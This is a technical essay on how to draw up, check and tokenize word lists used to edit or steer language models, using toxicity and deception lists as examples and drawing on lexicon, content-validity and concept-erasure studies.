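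This method samples from texts instead of memory, so it can find words that nobody would guess. When Chinese websites censored the name of the artist Ai Weiwei, people began to write "AWW" or the Chinese word for "love", which sounds like "Ai". The starting documents still limit what the method finds. If none of them contains a veiled threat, the program is unlikely to suggest the words used in one. Many researchers skip such precautions. *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis* (2026) criticises recent text-analysis systems for treating document selection, sometimes by keyword, as a practical chore, even though it determines which themes they can discover.

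### Borrowing a published lexicon

A published lexicon saves work, lets researchers compare results, and has usually been checked to some extent. Several cover toxicity. HurtLex is based on an Italian linguist's collection of hurtful words, sorted into 17 categories and translated semi-automatically into more than 50 languages. The categories include animals and plants, because people use their names as insults. Meta's Toxicity-200 covers 200 languages and is used to detect insults and obscenities that a translation system adds to a harmless sentence. The best known is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which the image library Shutterstock made to keep certain words out of its search suggestions.

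Each of these was a sensible sample for its original purpose. A company that filters search suggestions can use a broad list because blocking a harmless word has almost no downside, and it doesn't need to cover threats or polite contempt. Someone who reuses this list to edit a language model is therefore working with a list that includes harmless words and leaves out threats and polite contempt.

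The makers of C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models, borrowed the Shutterstock list. They started from a copy of the web made in April 2019 and applied several filters, one of which deleted every page that contained a word on the list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection with and without that filter to find out what it had deleted.

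| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word filter | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word filter | 365 million | 156 billion |
| Difference | 30 million (8%) | 42 billion (21%) |

The deleted pages were therefore about 1,400 tokens long on average, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. We would expect this difference because a single listed word is enough to delete a page, and longer pages are more likely to contain one. Dodge and colleagues also found that the filter disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, including text in African American English and text discussing LGBTQ+ identities. The list's makers presumably didn't intend this. They had judged words by how offensive they looked in a search box, but some groups use those words in ordinary conversation or to discuss their own lives.

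Other studies suggest that this is a general problem with filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The strategies reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups even less represented in the data. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that some words on the usual lists also have harmless meanings. Filters also miss some harmful text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), all four filters examined kept a sentence that an annotator described as sexualising people on a racial basis.

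The same mechanism probably applies to model editing, though the percentages from data filtering can't be assumed to carry over. If a listed word is common in one community's everyday speech, the vectors that promote it help the model write in that community's style, and an edit guided by the list would weaken those vectors.

### What happens when researchers reuse each other's lists

Much of the evidence on borrowed lists comes from research on social bias in text. Researchers in that field use word embeddings, which are vectors learned from the words that tend to occur around each word. They choose a list of seed words for a group, such as women, and another for a quality, such as unpleasantness, and measure how closely the two sets of vectors align. Choosing a concept direction for an edit is similar enough that the same faults are likely to appear.

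In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers and traced their origins. Some papers used several sources. Seven took words from the texts under study, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, six borrowed from the social sciences, five chose words by hand, and three adapted dictionaries or similar resources. Two used crowd workers, and two used government statistics, such as census records of names. The reasons for choosing particular words were often missing. In one case, Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

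In their main demonstration, they imagine a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, using 20 resampled versions of each collection. Then they measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The two genres looked alike with some lists and far apart with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper the list came from.

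Part of this variation is systematic, because the lists sample different domains. One list has words such as "woman" and "she", another has "nun", "heroine" and "actress", and a third has stereotypically female jobs such as "nanny" and "hairdresser". All six lists have a label like "female", so a researcher can't see these differences from the labels alone.

Other lists already included the association they were supposed to test for. One for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which guarantees some association between women and housework. A list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". Antoniak and Mimno also scored how well pairs of lists separate, from 0 to 1. Lists for career and family scored 0.933, while lists of Black and white Americans' surnames scored 0.050, partly because both contained "harris" and "robinson".

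In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues repeated Antoniak and Mimno's study. The original code was not public, so they rewrote it from the paper's description and asked Antoniak about missing details. They again found that the measured bias varied greatly between lists for the same category. Antoniak and Mimno had also reported that, across their collections of text, a single direction captures the difference between two lists less well when the lists are similar. van der Togt and colleagues confirmed this for Wikipedia and New York Times articles, but in the two collections of book reviews the relationship was almost absent or slightly reversed. A list that works on one kind of text may therefore need retesting on another.

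### Expanding a few seeds

An editor can also start with a few good words and have a program add related ones. PISCES, a method for erasing a concept from a model's weights, works this way. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) published every step and an example list in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*.

PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a vector down into a few reusable directions called features. A neuron's value vector may mix several concepts, and the autoencoder makes it possible to remove one and leave the others. The word list determines which features belong to the concept. This is how the process went for the concept "Culture of Greece" in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

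First, a program took the Wikipedia article on the concept, removed very common words, and ranked the remaining tokens by TF-IDF. This score is high for a token that is frequent in one text and rare elsewhere. A usual version is

$$\text{tf-idf}(t) = \text{tf}(t) \times \ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where $\text{tf}(t)$ is the token's relative frequency in the article, $N$ is the number of articles in a background collection, and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number of those that contain the token. A token found in all 2,000 of 2,000 articles scores zero, because ln 1 = 0. For one found in only 20, the frequency is multiplied by ln 100, or about 4.6.

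The researchers then picked two to five seed tokens by hand. For Greek culture they chose "Greek" and "Greece", which ranked first and second, and "Athens", which ranked eleventh. A program added versions with different capitalization and any tokens whose embeddings were close to those of the seeds. The resulting list has 14 tokens. Five are versions of "Greek", three of "Greece" and two of "Athens". The other four are "Greeks", "Athenian", "Griechenland" (German for Greece) and "griech", the beginning of the German word for Greek.

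Next, the program applied vocabulary projection to every feature and kept those whose associated tokens included more than four from the list. A person then reviewed the remaining features, usually in under a minute. The researchers accepted one feature that promoted "Greek", "Greeks", "Greece" and similar tokens, but rejected another that promoted "Italians", "Spaniards" and "Egyptians" along with "Greece". Finally, they dropped any feature whose removal clearly lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

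The list names a country, its people, its language and its capital. It contains nothing from the culture itself.

| Facet of Greek culture | Tokens on the list | Examples of words it could have included |
|---|---|---|
| Names for the country, people, language and capital | 14 | |
| Mythology | 0 | Zeus, Olympus |
| Religion | 0 | Orthodox, icon |
| Philosophy | 0 | Plato, Socrates |
| Literature and theatre | 0 | Homer, Sophocles |
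| Art and architecture | 0 | Parthenon, sculpture |
| Music and dance | 0 | bouzouki, lyre |
| Food and drink | 0 | feta, ouzo |

The Wikipedia article covers many of these facets, so the original population was reasonable. But the researchers chose three seeds that all name places or people from those places, which left out the other facets, and expansion by similarity then added close relatives of the seeds. The threshold made coverage worse because it counts tokens, not words. A feature that raises all five versions of "Greek" passes with just one word, while a feature for "Zeus", "Apollo" and "Athena" scores zero. The manual check only removes features, so it protects against construct-irrelevant variance but can't correct underrepresentation.

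Does the omission matter? A feature that promotes "Greek" might be active whenever the model discusses anything Greek, in which case removing it could disrupt the food and the philosophy too. The results are mixed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the edit with questions written from the Wikipedia entry and general knowledge of the concept, so their test did not depend on the token list. After the edit, Gemma kept 27% of its original accuracy on Greek culture. The average for all eleven concepts was 14%, and for golf it was 4%. Only uranium and pornography did worse than Greek culture, and none of the features selected for those two matched the intended concept. (For uranium, they represented nuclear matters in general.)

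Greek culture received a perfect score for how well its features matched the concept, which looks generous. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give no credit to a feature that represents sports when the target is baseball, and by the same reasoning a feature for everything Greek is too broad for Greek culture. Still, these numbers don't prove that the short list caused the weaker erasure. The model might store Greek culture in more places than golf, and nobody has repeated the edit with a broader list.

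### Asking a language model

A language model can write hundreds of candidate words in a few seconds, in many languages, including slang that an editor may not know. The population they come from is harder to describe, because it consists of what the model tends to write in reply to a particular prompt. That depends on its training text and on later training that discourages offensive language. A model may refuse to list slurs or offer only mild ones, which leaves the most severe facet with the fewest words. Ten answers from the same model are also less independent than answers from ten people.

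Language models can also judge words from other sources, but the prompt can bias their judgments. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, used a model to decide whether groups of tokens belonged to a concept. They warn that a prompt containing both the tokens and the concept's name invites confirmation bias, since a model given the name "Harry Potter" may accept "wizard" or "magic" as evidence of it. They therefore used one prompt to get a description of the tokens without mentioning the concept, and another to check whether that description fits the concept. The same precaution would suit a deception list, because words such as "secret" and "hide" look suspicious to anyone who knows what the list is for.

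### Harvesting words from the model itself

The remaining method is to take the words from the model itself. The editor runs relevant texts through the model, reads the tokens that score highest in a projection, and lists the ones that seem to fit. Anthropic's researchers did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The readout can show every word collected this way, and the editor may find associations that no person would have thought of.

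A word list drawn from the model's own projections is circular. Suppose a model uses three neurons when it misleads someone. The first raises the scores of "fake" and "lie", the second raises "sure" and "trust", and the third raises fragments that mean nothing to a reader. The editor recognises "fake" and "lie" in the projections and lists them, then ranks every neuron by how strongly it raises the listed words. The first neuron comes out near the top because the words were taken from it. The other two are missed because the editor could not recognise deception in their tokens. If the editor then removes the first neuron and checks the projection for "fake" and "lie" again, their scores will probably be lower, and the edit will appear to have worked.

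The population here is the set of concepts that the readout can display in words people recognise. Suslik and colleagues give some evidence of how much this leaves out. They grouped neurons in two models into features and looked for features connected with each of 18 concepts, such as baseball and Halloween. They searched once using the text tokens that most activated each feature, and once using the tokens that the feature raised in a vocabulary projection.

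| Model | Features per concept found from activating tokens | Features per concept found from projected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.2 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3 | 11.4 |

For the Second World War in Gemma, the activating tokens led to 15 features and the projected tokens to none. Someone who collected words only from projections could have concluded that the model had no features for the subject. The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because a feature may respond to a concept without making the model write about it. A language model also did the labelling. But someone editing the model to remove a concept, and not just the words for it, can't ignore the features that respond to it.

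Suslik and colleagues also retested PISCES, which finds features through projections, on eight concepts. When Gemma wrote its own answers, the edit reduced its accuracy from 62% to 6.5%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%, its accuracy fell only from 74% to 60.5%. Llama showed the same pattern. The edited models had mostly stopped producing the answers but could often still pick them from a list, which is about what we would expect from an edit that targets features by the words they promote.

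Harvested words are still useful as suggestions, because people recognise words better than they recall them and a projection supplies many candidates. But the editor cannot cite the same readout as evidence that the list is complete or that the edit succeeded. That evidence has to come from words or texts with a different origin. Harvesting from one set of prompts and testing on another helps less than it seems to, because both steps rely on the same readout and miss the same things.

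### Drawing words facet by facet

Since each route misses different things, it makes sense to combine them and to do so separately for every facet in the written description. A workable procedure is:

1. Ask several people, including some from the groups that the concept affects, to write words for one facet at a time. They should work alone and see no readouts beforehand. Pool everything they write, since words that only one person thinks of are normal and usually relevant.
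2. Collect texts that show the facet and similar texts that don't, and have a program rank the words that distinguish them. For concealment, the texts could be accounts of cover-ups alongside accounts of ordinary privacy. Let people choose from the ranking.
3. Add suitable entries from published lexicons, from a language model and from the edited model's readouts. Record where each word came from.
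4. Merge different spellings and forms of a word into one entry, so that five versions of "Greek" count once.
5. Decide how much each facet should matter, and draw words from its pool accordingly. If profanity has 200 candidates and threats have 12, taking all of them would produce a profanity list.
6. Set aside some words from every facet before choosing the edit, and use them only to test it. Leave the harvested words out of this reserve.

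Some pools will stay nearly empty. People asked for words about omission may think of little besides "withhold" and "omit", and for implicit hate they may find only words that are also common in friendly text. The editor should leave those gaps and report them. Filling them with loosely related words would make the list look balanced, but the edit would then target something other than the intended concept.

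## Checking the list with judges, texts and rival lists

Even a list that several people drew up facet by facet can include words that don't belong and omit words that do. Before changing the model, an editor can check for both faults by having people rate the words, counting the words in texts that people have already labelled, and comparing the list with other lists for the same concept.

### Rating each word

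In 1975 Charles Lawshe, a psychologist who worked on employment tests, proposed a simple way to put a number on judges' opinions. Each judge says whether an item is essential. *Calculating CVR*, a guide from Salisbury University, gives the formula for the resulting content validity ratio as

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

where $n_e$ is the number of judges who call the item essential and $N$ is the number who respond. The ratio is −1 if nobody calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and 1 if everyone does. If six of eight judges call a word essential, it scores (6 − 4) / 4 = 0.5.

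If eight judges decided by tossing coins, six or more would endorse a word about 14% of the time, and seven or more would do so 3.5% of the time. An editor who wants to rule out luck at the conventional 5% level therefore needs seven of the eight judges to endorse the word, which is a content validity ratio of 0.75.

Asking whether an item is "essential" also works better for job skills than for words. A pilot must be able to read an altimeter, but hardly any word is essential to a list that contains its synonyms. The content validity index, which is common in nursing research, avoids this problem by asking judges how relevant each item is, usually on a scale from 1 to 4. The item-level index is the share of judges who answer 3 or 4. Here are invented ratings from eight judges for a short deception list.

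| Word | Judges who say "essential" | CVR | Judges who say "relevant" | Item-level index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deceive | 8 | 1.00 | 8 | 1.00 |
| mislead | 7 | 0.75 | 8 | 1.00 |
| trick | 6 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.88 |
| bluff | 3 | −0.25 | 6 | 0.75 |
| secret | 1 | −0.75 | 3 | 0.38 |

A content validity index can also be calculated for the whole list. Polit and Beck, in *The content validity index* (2006), found that nurse researchers calculated it in two ways without acknowledging the difference. One is the share of items that every judge considers relevant, which is 2 out of 5 here, or 0.40. The other is the average of the item-level indexes, which is 0.80. A reader who sees only "content validity index: 0.80" can't tell how much the judges disagreed.

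The usual cut-offs are 0.78 for an item and 0.90 for the average. The item-level index has a further weakness, which Polit, Beck and Owen discuss in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007): it makes no allowance for judges who agree by chance. They correct it with a modified kappa,

$$\kappa^* = \frac{I - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

where $I$ is the item-level index and $p_c$ is the probability of getting exactly that number of "relevant" answers if every judge guessed at even odds. For "bluff", $p_c$ is 28/256, or about 0.11, and the corrected value is 0.72 instead of 0.75. The correction is much larger for small panels. Two judges out of three give an index of 0.67, but a kappa of only 0.47. Even odds may be too generous an assumption for word lists. Someone has already chosen the candidates because they look suitable, so a judge who isn't paying attention will probably approve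 most of them.

A bigger problem is that ratings can expose irrelevant words but not missing ones, because judges rate only the words on the list. If the editor applies a cut-off of 0.78, "bluff" and "secret" are removed and the average rises from 0.80 to 0.96. The list then passes comfortably, although it has lost its only word for concealment. A list containing only "deceive" would score the maximum of 1.

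The judges therefore also need to say what is missing. It is better to give them the written description first and have them write a few words for each facet before they see the list. Asking "Is anything missing?" at the end will draw few suggestions, because people recall words badly and a long list in front of them makes it harder. If several judges write a word that the list lacks, the editor should consider adding it. The judges can then see the full list and say which facets it has too few words for, even if they can't think of words to add.

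### Who should judge

Content validity studies usually recruit experts, but it isn't obvious who is an expert on toxicity. Sap and colleagues compared people's toxicity ratings with their identities and beliefs in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). In one part of the study, 173 people rated about 600 posts. Those with more conservative and traditionalist attitudes rated vulgar language as more toxic, and more conservative raters gave higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English. A panel's politics could thus affect the share of swear words in a toxicity list. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs better than they matched other people's ratings.

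Outsiders may rate content as more or less toxic than members of the targeted group do, depending on the group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. An editor therefore can't correct for an unrepresentative panel by shifting all its ratings in one direction.

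We can't infer much about individuals from these group differences. In *PluriHarms* (2026), ten of thirteen demographic and psychological traits predicted how harmful people found a prompt, but together they explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from differences between the prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only two rater characteristics with a consistent effect across all three splits of the data were whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular item and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Both are so close to a toxicity rating that they hardly explain it.

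All these studies asked about whole texts, and people may disagree either more or less about isolated words. Still, it makes sense to include judges from the affected groups because they are more likely to know the words. Suppose two of eight judges belong to a group that a little-known slur targets, and only they recognise it. If the other six answer "not essential", the ratio is (2 − 4) / 4 = −0.5 and the slur drops off the list. If the six leave the question blank, $N$ falls to 2 and the ratio is 1, the maximum. The editor should offer a "don't know" option and report the number of people behind each score. For deception, judges will probably disagree largely about whether omission or concealment counts, and the written description should settle that before anyone rates a word.

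Language models could do some of the judging. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) recommends methods that use them because they are scalable and replicable. Replicability depends a lot on details such as the prompt. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) used models to find words that have gained or lost a hateful meaning. They first showed a small model the dictionary definitions of 2,503 words, without the words themselves, and asked whether each word had both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning. The model answered yes for 2,427 words when the prompt included two solved examples and some quotations, but for only 522 without them.

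The researchers then had two larger Google models assess the 522 words, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once in that of a modern one, and selected the words on which the two answers differed. These selections overlapped by only about 20% on average between runs of the same model, and by about 5% between the two models. Judging whether a word was hateful a century ago is harder than judging whether it is hateful now, so these figures probably understate how consistent a model would be on an ordinary toxicity list. But an editor who reports the result of a single run cannot tell how consistent the model is on that list.

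### Counting the words in labelled texts

A check with texts depends less on what people think of a word in isolation. The editor needs a set of texts that people have labelled by facet and a set of harmless ones. The coverage of a facet is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{texts in the facet that contain any listed word}}{\text{all texts in the facet}}$$

and the same fraction for the harmless texts gives the false alarm rate. In this invented example, the list does well overall.

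| Facet | Texts | Texts with a listed word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| Insult | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Threat | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Implicit hate | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| All toxic texts | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Harmless texts | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |

The 80% mostly reflects how many of the texts contain profanity. Weighting the facets equally would give an average of 50%, which would still hide the 2%. The editor should therefore publish the rows along with the total. Each row also needs enough texts. If a facet has only ten and the list matches none, its true coverage could still be as high as about 26%.

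Something similar happens with real data. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, searched three collections of social media posts for 1,532 slurs from Hatebase, a crowd-sourced database of hate speech terms, and 298 swear words from another site. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. "Abuse" means offensive language that is intentional or aimed at someone, and includes hate speech.

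| Collection | Abusive posts with a listed word | Other offensive posts with one | Normal posts with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 26% | 41% | 6% |
| Founta | 54% | 87% | 8% |
| Davidson | 98% | 99.9% | 96% |

In the Founta collection, 82% of the abusive and offensive posts combined contain a listed word. But nearly half of the posts in the abuse column, which annotators had labelled as hate, contain none. These posts barely affect the combined figure because the other offensive posts outnumber them by more than five to one.

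Davidson and colleagues collected their tweets by searching for Hatebase terms, as they explain in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), so nearly all the tweets contain one, including the harmless ones. The collection can't reveal words missing from Hatebase, but it does show how often tweets that contain a listed term are hateful or offensive. Most of the people who labelled each tweet agreed that it was hate speech in only 5% of cases. They judged 76% offensive but not hateful, and about 17% neither. Hatebase is therefore a poor list for finding hate speech but a fairly good one for finding offensive language.

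To check coverage, the editor needs texts collected without a word list. Rahman and colleagues collected such texts for *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021). They propose measuring how well a collection can expose gaps in a list by dividing the number of hateful posts without a known hate word by the number with one. A collection made entirely by keyword search scores zero. Theirs scored 14.6%, so about 13% of its hateful posts contained no known hate word.

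The choice of harmless texts matters just as much, because almost any toxicity list would look precise if tested only on recipes and weather reports. The editor should include the kinds of text that the written description of toxicity excludes, such as complaints about racism, quotations of abuse and sex education.

Counts for individual words show which entries produce the false matches. *MuTox* (2024), a study of toxic speech in audio recordings, includes such a check of Meta's Toxicity-200 list. Of the 110 English entries that turned up, 59 had a precision (the share of matches that are toxic) above 0.4. "Stupid" and "fool" were among the worst, because they occurred often and were usually harmless. Variations on two common swear words had a precision above 0.8. Slurs were also precise but found little of the toxic speech. A panel of judges would very likely have rated "stupid" as relevant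 to toxicity, so their ratings wouldn't have shown how often its matches are harmless.

A word list for deception will have low coverage whatever the editor does, because its words only name the behaviour. The false alarm rate is still worth measuring, especially on fraud warnings and detective stories.

### A general list applied to financial reports

The classic case of a list full of irrelevant words comes from finance. Researchers judged the tone of company documents by counting negative words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a resource for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested the list on 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. By their classification, 73.8% of the "negative" words counted were not negative in a financial context. The most common words counted were "tax", "costs",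 "capital" and "loss", of which only "loss" belonged on the list. The list also included "vice", which usually came before "president" in these reports.

Some of the irrelevant words added bias as well as noise. "Mine", "cancer" and "crude" identify mining, pharmaceutical and oil companies, so a program that counts them as negative partly measures which industry a company is in. In one mining company's report for 1999, "mine" alone made up more than a quarter of the negative count.

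The Harvard list also had gaps. Loughran and McDonald examined every word that appeared in at least 5% of the reports and compiled their own list of 2,337 negative words. It includes "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement", none of which were on the Harvard list.

Loughran and McDonald's figure of 73.8% rests on their own judgement of what is negative, but they also tested both lists against stock returns. If tone matters to investors, companies whose reports are more negative should do worse on the stock market in the days after filing. This pattern was clear with the new list and absent with the Harvard list, though the correlations were tiny (−0.021 and −0.004), as one would expect with share prices, which are noisy. When Loughran and McDonald gave less weight to words that were very frequent or appeared in most reports, the two lists produced similar results, because irrelevant words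 do less damage if the weights happen to suppress them.

"Liability" and "cancer" presumably belong on the Harvard list of negative words when the text is everyday language. The list's judges might have rejected both words if they had known it would be used on annual reports, so anyone editing a model should tell the panel of judges what kind of text the model will write.

Like "vice", many words on toxicity lists also have a harmless meaning. Of 6,696 words that Franzese and colleagues looked up in Wiktionary, at least 2,503 had both an offensive sense and a neutral one. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, point out that Hatebase lists "India" as a slur. They wanted to expand their list automatically, and "India" would have brought in the names of other countries. They cleaned six published lists, one of which had 11,008 entries, and were left with 749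 words. They then used a program to find similar words and rejected 36% of the results by hand.

### Comparing rival lists

If two lists claim to measure the same concept, one would expect them to have a good deal in common. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of different items on the two lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

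The Jaccard index is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. Fried (2017), in *The 52 symptoms of major depression*, applied it to seven widely used depression scales, which researchers tend to treat as interchangeable. The index averaged 0.36 across pairs of scales and ranged from 0.26 to 0.61. Of the 52 symptoms the scales covered, only 12% appeared on all seven scales, while 40% appeared on just one. A result obtained with one scale may therefore not hold with another.

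Word lists for toxicity seem to overlap even less. Franzese and colleagues merged nine published lists of hateful, abusive or profane words, which reduced 30,062 entries to 21,263. Even if each of the 8,799 repeats belonged to a different word, about 59% of the words were on only one list. The comparison with depression is a little unfair, because some of the nine lists cover profanity and others cover slurs, and their sizes range from 233 to 8,478. Lists of positive and negative words also overlap little. The six in *Impact of Sentiment Detection to Recognize Toxic and Subversive Online Comments* (2018) each contain thousands of words, but only 394 words are on all six.

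Differences in length can make the Jaccard index misleading. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) compares the Shutterstock list, with 403 words, to a list of 958 words that Google supposedly bans. Together they contain 965 different words, so they share 396. Their Jaccard index is only 0.41, even though 98% of the shorter list is on the longer one. An editor should therefore also divide the number of shared words by the length of the shorter list. With so much overlap, one list may be partly copied from the other, or both from a third, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence for either.

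A list's name may not be enough to identify which entries a study used. Franzese and colleagues count 8,228 entries in HurtLex, while Ali and colleagues count 11,008. For Hatebase, their counts are 2,589 and 1,565. Anyone who borrows a list should publish the exact copy they used.

Fried compared symptoms, so two scales that asked about insomnia in different words still matched on that symptom. Comparing words directly misses synonyms. Suppose list A has "lie", "fib" and "perjury", list B has "untruth", "falsehood" and "fabricate", and list C has "lie", "hide" and "withhold". The index is 0 for A and B and 0.2 for A and C, even though A and B both cover only lying and C also covers concealment and omission. If the editor replaces each word with its facet, the index becomes 1 for A and B and 1/3 for A and C, which describes the lists much better.

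Low overlap in the facets that the lists cover is a sign that at least one list is incomplete. High overlap is weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because they may all have the same gap. For example, profanity lists could all agree and still contain no threats. Whether a difference between lists changes an edit also depends on the directions they produce inside the model, which cannot be determined from the words alone.

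### Whether anyone has done this for a model edit

No published study seems to have formally validated the content of a token list used for a model edit. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for language models, describes a similar gap in that field, where checking the content validity of newly written test items is crucial but rare.

Some related work tests lists against other evidence. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model towards anger by changing its activations while it wrote. The study used the Shutterstock list to count swear words in the output, and three people rated the output's coherence and emotional tone. The human ratings make the study less dependent on the list, though they don't establish what the list covers.

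*From Stories to Features* (2026) compares word counts with steering scores more directly. For each concept, the researchers selected the 20 words that appeared in more stories about the concept than about its opposite, then steered the model Qwen3-8B towards the concept. Doubling the steering strength from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the selected words from 2.83% to 3.99% of the output, but raised the average score for how well the steering worked only from 1.33 to 1.35. Across concepts, the correlation between the increase in these words and the score was 0.36. An editor who relied on the word count would have concluded that the stronger setting was clearly better.

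*AutoLexSteer* (2026), a method that steers models with pairs of word lists, comes closest to checking content. One list contains associations with a target word, and the other contains associations with a related word that is easily confused with it. GPT-4o judges whether the lists belong to the same subject area, whether each suggests its own word better than the other, whether either gives its word away, and whether they are balanced in difficulty and style. The comparison with a related word would also be useful for deception, where the second list could be about privacy or fiction. But GPT-4o is not asked what the lists leave out.

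## Turning words into the model's tokens

A list that has passed these checks still consists of words, but the unembedding matrix has rows only for tokens. The editor therefore has to convert each word with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for a particular model. This conversion can undo much of the work on coverage.

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur most often in a large collection of text, and joins them into a new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often more than 100,000 tokens. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer words stay split into fragments that they share with other words.

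### Words that split

How many words split into several tokens depends on the model. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) chose 20 ambiguous English words for a test but could use only those that were single tokens. The two Qwen3.5 models they tested keep all 20 whole, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained for reasoning, keeps only 13. An editor who moves a word list to another model therefore has to check it again.

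Word fragments also appear when an editor reads a model's vectors. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, examined mGPT, a small multilingual model. One of its neurons raises the scores of "fraud", "conspiracy" and "propaganda", and of the fragments "dece", "manipul", "incomp" and "ignor". The fragments could stand for "deceive", "manipulate", "incompetent" and "ignorant", but "decent", "incomplete" and "ignore" begin the same way. If mGPT splits "deceive" and "manipulate" at those points, a search for whole words will miss two of the neuron's clearest links to deception.

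The next table shows how splitting words into tokens can affect a short deception list. The splits are invented, because real ones vary by tokenizer and anyone editing a model has to look them up.

| Facet | Words that stay whole | Words that split | Words lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | lie, fake, fraud | f·ib, per·jury | 2 of 5 |
| Misleading truths | mislead | equiv·ocate, pal·ter, half·-·truth | 3 of 4 |
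| Omission | omit | with·hold, gloss·over | 2 of 3 |
| Concealment | hide, secret, conceal, disguise | ob·fusc·ate | 1 of 5 |
| False impressions through actions | pretend, trap | dec·oy, mas·quer·ade | 2 of 4 |
| All | 11 words | 10 words | 10 of 21 |

Dropping every word that splits into multiple tokens removes nearly half the list. Concealment rises from 24% of the entries to 36%, while misleading truths fall from 19% to 9%. The judges who approved the original list never saw these proportions. The remaining words also tend to be common ones with many uses unrelated to deception. For example, the list keeps "secret" and "hide" but loses "perjury" and "obfuscate", so it becomes less relevant to deception as well as less complete.

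Keeping the first fragment of each split word would put "per", "half" and "with" on a list of deception words. Some fragments are safe, such as "griech" on the PISCES list for Greek culture, because few German words unrelated to Greece begin with it.

### Finding a vector for a word without its own token

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) measured how much of a word its fragments preserve. They took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each one in two, so that "airport" became "air" and "port". Then they tried to pick out the original word's Jacobian lens direction among all 500.

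| Vector used to find the word | Words identified correctly, range across five models |
|---|---|
| First fragment's direction | 29.0–58.2% |
| Average of both fragments' directions | 23.4–66.8% |
| Vector derived from the model's processing of both fragments | 98.0–99.8% |

To derive the third kind of vector, they put the split word into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember a concept and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris". They read the residual stream at positions in that last sentence and computed

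$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\bigl(h_t(C) - \mu_t\bigr)$$

where $h_t(C)$ is the residual stream at position $t$ when the prompt contains concept $C$, $\mu_t$ is the usual background at that position, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. The sentence about Paris is the same for every concept, so what is left after the subtraction should come mostly from $C$. An editor could use such vectors for "perjury" and "obfuscate" instead of dropping them. They may work less well there than in the test, because the test words were common enough to have tokens of their own and a model has probably learned less about a word such as "palter".

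The same method works for phrases such as "cover up", "leave out" and "white lie", which deception lists need more than toxicity lists do. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a model has to represent the concept of a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". The Jacobian lens shows "black", which could equally be part of "black coffee". Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" loses their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector.

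Another approach, the template lens, prepares vectors for a fixed set of concepts. Gong and colleagues gave it 38,400 concepts and tested it on 2,400 sentences, each of which required the model to use an unstated concept of several tokens. Only 25.7% of the required concepts were in the set, a small sample of a domain that includes phrases. Their own method takes the tokens that the lens shows as possible first words and has the model complete them. With the Jacobian lens, it proposed the right concept for 30.1% to 56.4% of the sentences, depending on the model. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases. Most failures therefore came from concepts missing from the candidates, another case of construct underrepresentation.

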